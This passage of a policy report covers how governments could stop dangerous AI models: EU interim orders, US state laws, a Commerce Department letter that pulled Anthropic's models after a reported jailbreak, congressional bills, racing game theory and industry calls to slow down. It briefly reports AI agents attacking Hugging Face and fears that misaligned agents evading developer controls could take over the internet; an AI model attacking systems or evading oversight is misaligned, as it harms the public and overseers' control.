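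Under a quicker route in the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. No minimum period applies.

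The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, so a model with weak safeguards would probably meet the infringement condition. But if a developer has fully followed the Code of Practice and its model turns out to be dangerous in a way that nobody foresaw, the company could argue that it has infringed nothing. It could also argue that the Commission had no authority to create such a strong power in a set of procedural rules, since Article 93 itself mentions no interim orders. Nobody has yet tested either argument in court.

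The Commission's record with similar powers suggests that it would not act quickly. In December 2025 it opened a competition case against Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to let them back in while the case continued, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026). Six months is slow for an emergency measure. The order was only the second interim order under competition rules that have applied since 2004, according to the European Commission (2026). Full proceedings take longer. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later.

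### The first requests for information

The AI Office started at the bottom of this ladder, with requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, 22 days after the powers took effect. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests to journalists on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une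 série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 other companies (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks.

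Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for not answering the letters, even though the heading, "Simple request for information", made them look optional. For certain finished AI products, according to Mondaq, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered and risks a fine only if it answers falsely.

### Testing without powers in the UK

A developer that refused to give UK AISI a model, or ignored what the institute found, would break no British law. Sector regulators can act within their own fields, so the medicines regulator can deal with an AI diagnostic tool and the financial regulator with an automated lender, but none of them is responsible for frontier models as such. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that breaches the Online Safety Act. That law covers illegal and harmful content, so a model does not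 breach it just by being able to break into company networks.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the British framework "patchy and confused". According to a briefing on Mondaq, the committee wants a law covering AI from development to use, an independent oversight body, and a statutory basis for UK AISI. A statutory basis would give the institute some protection from ministers, much as the House bill would for CAISI, but would not by itself let it give orders. The enforcement powers would presumably go to the new body.

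Like the committee, OpenAI has suggested replacing the sector-by-sector approach with AI-specific rules and giving the institute a central role. The government had been hinting at an AI bill for some time, but had not yet published a consultation when the committee reported. The remaining steps can take years. The government published its plans for the Online Safety Act in April 2019, Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and the first main duties became enforceable in March 2025, almost six years after the plans were published.

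### State laws in the US

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is similar, but will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

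The maximum first fine under the New York law is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. The EU could fine the same company about €15 million.

None of the three laws gives state officials a procedure for keeping a model off the market, and two of the states rejected proposals to ban the release of dangerous models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it before she signed the RAISE Act that December.

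That left transparency requirements. John Bailey defends them in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it holds companies to promises they have already made. This is a good argument against writing technical limits into statute, and the fate of the compute thresholds supports it. It is weaker when a company's plan is bad. California can penalise a developer for departing from its published plan, but a developer that accepts a large risk its plan allowed has not departed from it.

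### A voluntary order

The Trump administration took office wanting fewer rules on AI. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era export rule on AI, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities in April 2026, the White House began working on a way to see such models before their release.

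The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the event about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remarked that the order could not survive "a few last-minute calls" even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

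The order required federal agencies to set up a framework in which developers could choose to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before releasing it, and could agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it early. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides by a secret procedure which models count as "covered frontier models". A Just Security essay points out that the 30 days do not limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so the arrangement could keep a model from the public indefinitely. But the arrangement requires the developer's consent, and the order says it should not be read as a vetting or licensing regime, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), declined to publish it.

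### Eighteen days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

As requested in the order, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and worked with officials on the risks, HSF Kramer (2026) reports. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked access to its most dangerous abilities. Mythos 5, a model of the same class without some of those safeguards, was offered to selected customers.

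Amazon then warned the government that it had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards that would give any user Mythos-level abilities. Amazon was in an awkward position to raise this, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Anthropic did not deny that the jailbreak existed. It called such workarounds "simple" and said that other public models had similar ones, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

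On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's account, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Sources told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

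According to a list Transformer takes from Politico, the officials involved in the decision included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, three White House aides, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The list does not include Chris Fall, then head of CAISI. Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, and held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration on the Monday after the letter.

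S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler gave Congress a different account in July. Asked whether the ban had come from a call by Jassy, Kessler said it came from "our evaluation of the risks". When a member pressed for the bureau's own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does assessments. CAISI did apparently test the model a few days before the ban, so both accounts can be true. But if its tests had decided the matter, its director would presumably have been among the people deciding. The power to act lay with the export bureau, which did not examine the model, rather than with CAISI, which did.

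Restoring access to the models took longer than removing it. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening it. In the last week of June about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick ended the 18-day ban by lifting the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

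Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become "the long-term default".

### What the letter could and could not do

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) traces the power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The statute lets the Commerce Department send a company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular transaction because the goods might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about customers in China, and had sent one to Nvidia the year before. Applying one to every foreigner, including those living in the United States, had no precedent.

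The letter might not have held up in court. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, letting someone use a model may not count as exporting it, since the weights never leave the company's servers, and the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court has ruled on either point.

Export law also has limited reach. It governs what foreigners receive, and the letter did not forbid Anthropic to sell either model to Americans or to let its American staff use them. The models became unavailable in the US only because the company could not quickly check nationality. A developer that already checked its customers' passports could have kept selling in the US that evening. Anthropic could do the same in future if it expected another such letter and built the checks in advance. A licence requirement would do little about a model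 whose weights anyone can already download.

### Presidential regulation

*Presidential Regulation*, by the law professors Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), named this way of governing before the letter went out. Presidents of both parties have regulated parts of the economy directly, using powers that Congress delegated for trade or national security. The criticism is that this skips the usual steps for making a rule, from the published draft to review in court. Those steps are slow, but they tell companies what the rule is and give them a way to show that it is mistaken. Export control skips more of them than most fields do, because Congress exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that imposes them.

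Anthropic got none of them. The department published neither the letter nor its evidence. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign off, and Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personality conflicts. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising another of Rozenshtein's arguments, describes a government with enormous power over frontier AI and no legal framework for when to use it.

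Nobody in this dispute argued that a government should be unable to stop a model. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair statutory process. The complaint was that a government acting by letter, without a standard, can reward friends and punish enemies. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, which led some to suspect that the company was being punished for that earlier quarrel. The request to OpenAI weakens this suspicion, but only partly, because Anthropic received a ban rather than a request. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the evidence behind the letter, which is also a fair part of the complaint.

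In the government's defense, it acted in three days. Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday and was off the market by Friday night. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Amazon thought, criminals would have been using the model while a regulator following normal procedure was still drafting its notice. Some people who distrust the administration accept this argument. The newsletter Nonzero, which has raised the concern that a president could abuse privileged access to the best models, still asked whether Trump might be right to slow their release. The letter also gave the voluntary framework some force. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not come forward, which is why HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review is.

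The episode is decent evidence that an American government can move fast when it wants to, but much weaker evidence that it can move fast and be right. The warning came from a company with a commercial interest, and the government's own testers seem to have had little influence. Anthropic says competing products had, and kept, the flaw that took two models off the market worldwide. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If the other models were as easy to jailbreak, removing Fable protected nobody for those 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also objects that the government had no proportionate remedy available, such as a deadline for fixing the flaw.

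So far, governments have acted quickly on AI only by improvising, and more carefully designed powers have been slow. The Commerce Department needed three days, using a statute meant for other things. The EU needed 64 months to get from the proposal of the AI Act to its first request for information, and it is still unclear how long it would take to block anything. A regulator can act quickly and still follow procedure if the legislature has planned for emergencies. The US aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes. It used a statutory power to issue emergency orders and published the order with its reasons, and the airlines could have gone to court. China and the EU had already grounded the aircraft by then. But the US regulator had inspectors who understood aeroplanes and a law that said who could decide, and the 737 MAX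 did not carry passengers again in the US for more than 20 months, while the agency checked the repairs. The nearest equivalent to these emergency orders for AI is the interim orders in the EU's July regulation.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give the US government the power to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

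| Proposal | Status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others; the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

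The most important difference between the two bills is who a slow regulator would harm. Schiff's bill keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, so an understaffed regulator would hold up releases, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for more staff. Trahan's allows a model to go on sale unless the government steps in, so the same understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through. Without binding standards, the regulator would also have to argue with the developer's lawyers in each case about what "dangerous" means.

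The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. In that time, a capability that doubles every seven months would grow about six-fold, and one that doubles every four months about 23-fold. The delay would give the new regulator time to hire people who can evaluate models, and CAISI's difficulties suggest that hiring them will be slow.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, which the minority can use to block a vote. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote. After the November elections the Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to the podcast and research organisation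 80,000 Hours. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

80,000 Hours thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pushed for action on AI, and four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. 80,000 Hours doubts that a strong bill could survive a veto at the current level of concern, and expects that only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in would change that. Measures with wide support, such as whistleblower protections, are more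 likely to pass, and members could attach some of them to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs in both houses will be able to summon AI executives and question them under oath. 80,000 Hours suggests asking which models the leading companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety test results. A committee could get those answers within weeks, but it would still need a law or a willing Commerce Secretary to stop a model.

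## Competition, lobbying and agreements to slow down

A government that can stop a dangerous model may still choose not to. Stopping it costs money immediately and may hand a lead to a rival country, and the company will object. If officials prevent a disaster, nobody will see it, so they will have little to show for their decision.

### Why rivals race

Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 100. Each can pace itself, making every model safe before it builds the next, or it can race. If both make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, and each company that races costs both of them 20 in expected losses. If both pace themselves, each therefore ends up with 50. If only one races, it ends up with 80 − 20 = 60 and its rival with 20 − 20 = 0. If both race, each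 ends up with 50 − 40 = 10.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 60 by racing instead of 50 by pacing, and if B races, A gets 10 instead of nothing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 10 instead of the 50 each would get if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

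The numbers are invented, but many others would give the same result. Let *g* be the market share a company gains by racing (30 here) and *h* the expected loss that each racer inflicts on each company (20). The dilemma exists whenever *h* is above zero and below *g*. The table leaves out losses to people outside the two companies, which are the main reason to have a regulator.

A regulator could end this race with a fairly small fine. A fine of 15 for racing would leave a lone racer with 45, less than the 50 it gets by pacing, and would leave a company racing against another racer with −5 instead of 10. Any fine above *g* − *h*, which is 10 here, is enough. Both companies would end up richer, which is one reason companies in a race sometimes ask for regulation.

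But the government that would impose the fine is itself racing other countries. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 60 to the country that has it and −60 to the country that falls behind, and that, as before, each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 20.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 0, 0 | −80, 40 |
| **US races** | 40, −80 | −40, −40 |

Racing is again the better choice whatever the other side does. Because *g* is now 60, a government would also have to fear twice as large a loss before it preferred to pace. No higher authority can fine both countries. If China is racing, a US law that slows American companies moves the US from −40 to −80, so a president who believes this table will not sign it. President Trump has described the contest in similar terms. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that he said in September,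 "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place.

The tables assume that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. Suppose instead that one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster, so that racing by either company or both lowers each company's payoff by 40. A lone racer then gets 80 − 40 = 40, less than the 50 it would get by pacing. A company that trusts its rival to pace will therefore pace, and it will race only if it expects the rival to race, since racing would then get it 10 and pacing −20. The companies need reassurance more than punishment in this case. AI executives who say they fear catastrophe from anybody's model are describing a situation closer to this one, in which inspections and frank conversations could achieve a good deal.

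### What changes when cheating is visible

If the two companies in the first table agree to pace, a company that cheats gets 60 instead of 50. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and the penalty is *P*, cheating yields 60 − *qP* on average, so the agreement holds when *qP* is more than 10. With a penalty of 40, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of cheats. A country gains 40 by cheating, so with the same penalty even certain detection would only make it indifferent between cheating and complying.

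Countries can seldom penalise each other directly, but they can stop cooperating. Suppose the game repeats, and that after one side cheats, both race from then on. Let *δ* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperation holds if

*δ* ≥ (cheating payoff − pacing payoff) / (cheating payoff − racing payoff)

The threshold is (60 − 50)/(60 − 10) = 0.2 for the companies and (40 − 0)/(40 + 40) = 0.5 for the countries. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, *δ* to the power *k* has to meet the same threshold. With three-month rounds and *δ* = 0.8, the companies' agreement survives if they detect cheating within seven rounds, or almost two years. The countries' agreement survives only if they detect it within three rounds, or nine months.

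Trump's remark about second place matters here too, because if one successful cheat wins everything, there is no next round, *δ* is zero, and no threat to stop cooperating can work. Competition so far looks more like a repeated game. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short is valuable but hardly decisive, though AI that speeds up its own development could make it last longer.

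### One careful developer among careless ones

*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025, *Management Science*) examines whether a developer with good motives can limit the harm from AGI while competing in the market. The paper assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for safe AGI even if it does not maximise profits. It concludes that, even under these generous assumptions, a developer with such funders cannot minimise the harm from the unrestricted products of for-profit firms.

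Gans argues that once the unrestricted products are on sale, the careful developer can reduce their use only by outcompeting them, which would be prohibitively expensive. Because it would not spend that much, it does not deter the for-profit firms from developing their AGI in the first place. The abstract of the earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, stated more bluntly that the developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to do so.

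An example, which is not Gans's, shows how the cost arises. Suppose a customer values an unrestricted model at 100 and a safe one at 70, because the safe one refuses some requests, and each costs 20 to run. The for-profit firm can cut its price to 20, which leaves the customer 80 better off. To match that, the safe developer would have to pay customers 10 each to take its model, losing 30 on each one for as long as the rival stays in business.

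Gans's result depends on the assumption that for-profit firms are free to release unrestricted products, so a careful developer can counter them only by competing. A regulator that could keep such products off the market would remove the problem, which makes the paper a better argument for public oversight than for despair. The problem would also shrink if customers preferred the safe product, as a bank worried about lawsuits might.

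Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company can influence its rivals without driving them out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that leading "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy draws other companies into the race to advance AI as well as the "Race to the Top", which is a bad trade if the "top" is still not safe enough. Recruitment gives rivals a reason to copy practices that staff admire and that are easy to adopt, but much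 less reason to copy one that would make them lose the lead.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Companies also try to shape the rules directly. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100m that opposes strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own funds that year to help state candidates who favour light rules, and it has reportedly opposed a national AI regulator. Anthropic gave $20m to a group on the other side in February 2026.

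On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. The bill would forbid every other department, agency and officer to suspend a model, and it would override some state laws, including California's.

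People who want strict rules reacted harshly. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill took the rival FRONTIER Act, strengthened its override of state laws and its transparency rules, and weakened its enforcement. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, however, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. Bullock still found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act as then drafted, mainly because it gave regulators almost no authority to write new rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency.

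Bullock also gave the best argument for those weak points, which is that they are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's two best models offline with a letter that gave no published evidence. Under Anthropic's bill, the department would presumably have had to convince a judge first. The clause would protect both the public from arbitrary government and Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more in the drafting, but the clause would have the same effect either way.

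Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said congressional offices had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law. He also said Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a national standard that is stronger overall, and that Anthropic would rewrite the draft's clause on state laws to leave the states a larger role. He added that some members of Congress will not vote for an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere. That is a realistic account of Congress, but critics reply that a company makes a compromise much worse by opening the negotiation with it.

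The companies also have a more general case for taking part, which is that they know their systems better than anyone, and rules written without them may ban harmless things or miss dangerous ones. Some have asked for rules. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and AI's pace to that of the hobbits trying to hurry him. Anthropic is right that the public would be worse off if no developer asked for a law, but a developer that writes the first draft also decides what everyone else will debate.

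Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, distrusts proposals to combine AI regulation with antitrust exemptions. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The charge is that a rule that costs every company $50m a year barely affects the leaders but keeps newcomers out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Rules that apply only above a high revenue threshold, like New York's, largely avoid this problem, because newcomers do not have to follow them until they are large.

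### Capture without corruption

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often get the regulation they want, because a few companies with a great deal at stake will organise and lobby while millions of people with a little at stake will not. This can happen without bribery, and later scholars noticed that it can happen with hardly any lobbying, because an honest regulator who depends on the industry for information can drift towards the industry's view through ordinary conscientious work.

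Suppose an official has to decide how long a developer should test a new model before releasing it. The only people who have tested such a model work for developers. They say, truthfully, that their tests take three weeks and that longer testing would find little more. Outside critics want six months but can't say what the extra time would be for, because they have never run the tests. The official sets the period at three weeks, which is how long the largest companies already test.

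The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' own engineers do much of the work of certifying aircraft, because it could never employ enough specialists. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it told the agency that a new flight-control system could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees without updating the safety analysis that agency staff were using. In both 737 MAX crashes, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. If the agency had had its own engineers in the cockpit simulator, they would have had a good chance of noticing the higher limit.

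Placing officials inside companies does not necessarily prevent capture either. In his plan to give independent evaluators desks at AI companies, Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which they deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation, and one person he interviewed had watched "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. The supervisors needed the bankers' cooperation every day, which gave them good reason to be agreeable.

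Dependence is greater in AI than in either industry because the public sector has never built a frontier model. An oversight body can limit this dependence by getting information from several competing developers, academics and former employees, and by noticing when they disagree. The disagreement over Anthropic's bill was useful in this way, because Bullock and other lawyers outside the company read the text within days and told Congress which powers were missing.

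### Amodei's call to slow down

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause training their strongest models for six months, but none did. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and cited the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not think the call was genuine.

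On 12 September, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which Amodei treats as a warning to the whole industry. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

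The plan has three steps, which can overlap. First, each developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which would require their governments' help. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In the tables' terms, the evaluators raise the chance of catching a cheat, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any later promise.

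Leaders of Anthropic's competitors quickly expressed support. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right way forward and linked it to an earlier proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models before release. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of automated AI research.

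This support involved little commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while xAI had just raised $20bn to build faster. A company can agree that everyone should slow down and still race, since every player in the first table would also like the others to pace.

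Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first training phase of its own next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point of greatest danger. Under the voluntary version, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Under the legal version, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between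 12 and 18 months, which could roughly deliver what he asked for. Both totals overstate the delay, because staff and older models keep working during each wait.

Still, Anthropic will take on a cost that its rivals have not. According to the first table, no company would do this. The cost may be small, and customers, recruits and investors may reward the gesture. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that morning.

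### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among competitors to slow down is hard to tell apart from a cartel. US law forbids competitors to agree to limit output or hold back products, and a pact to release better models less often does both. Enforcers have also seen an agreement among competitors delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled by promising to stop. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson cited near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition, so he was unlikely to welcome a plan to slow them.

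Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks. Former officials agreed with Lehane. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any laboratory with a concern to a meeting. In 2014 the two US competition agencies had already stated that companies may share technical information about cyber threats.

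Most of this reassurance concerns sharing information, and Mondaq explains why it does not extend to Amodei's second step. Companies can tell each other about a flaw or an attack without affecting what they sell, but if they discuss release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress, they are discussing how they compete. Each company may slow down on its own for safety, but a coordinated slowdown raises much harder questions. Agency guidance would not fully protect the companies, because customers can also sue.

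On 18 September, within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* lists the case among the quarter's significant developments. The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, and public posts by executives who then kept releasing models seem weak evidence of one. Even so, the lawsuit gives AI companies' lawyers a reason to advise against discussing a slowdown with competitors.

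Rivals can lawfully campaign together for a statute that slows them all, because courts protect companies that jointly petition the government from antitrust liability. Once a statute requires a waiting period, a company that waits is only obeying the law. This removes most of the need for an antitrust waiver, but it returns the decision to governments.

### How governments responded

Trump dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Each company promised four layers of safeguards: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes what the auditors find.

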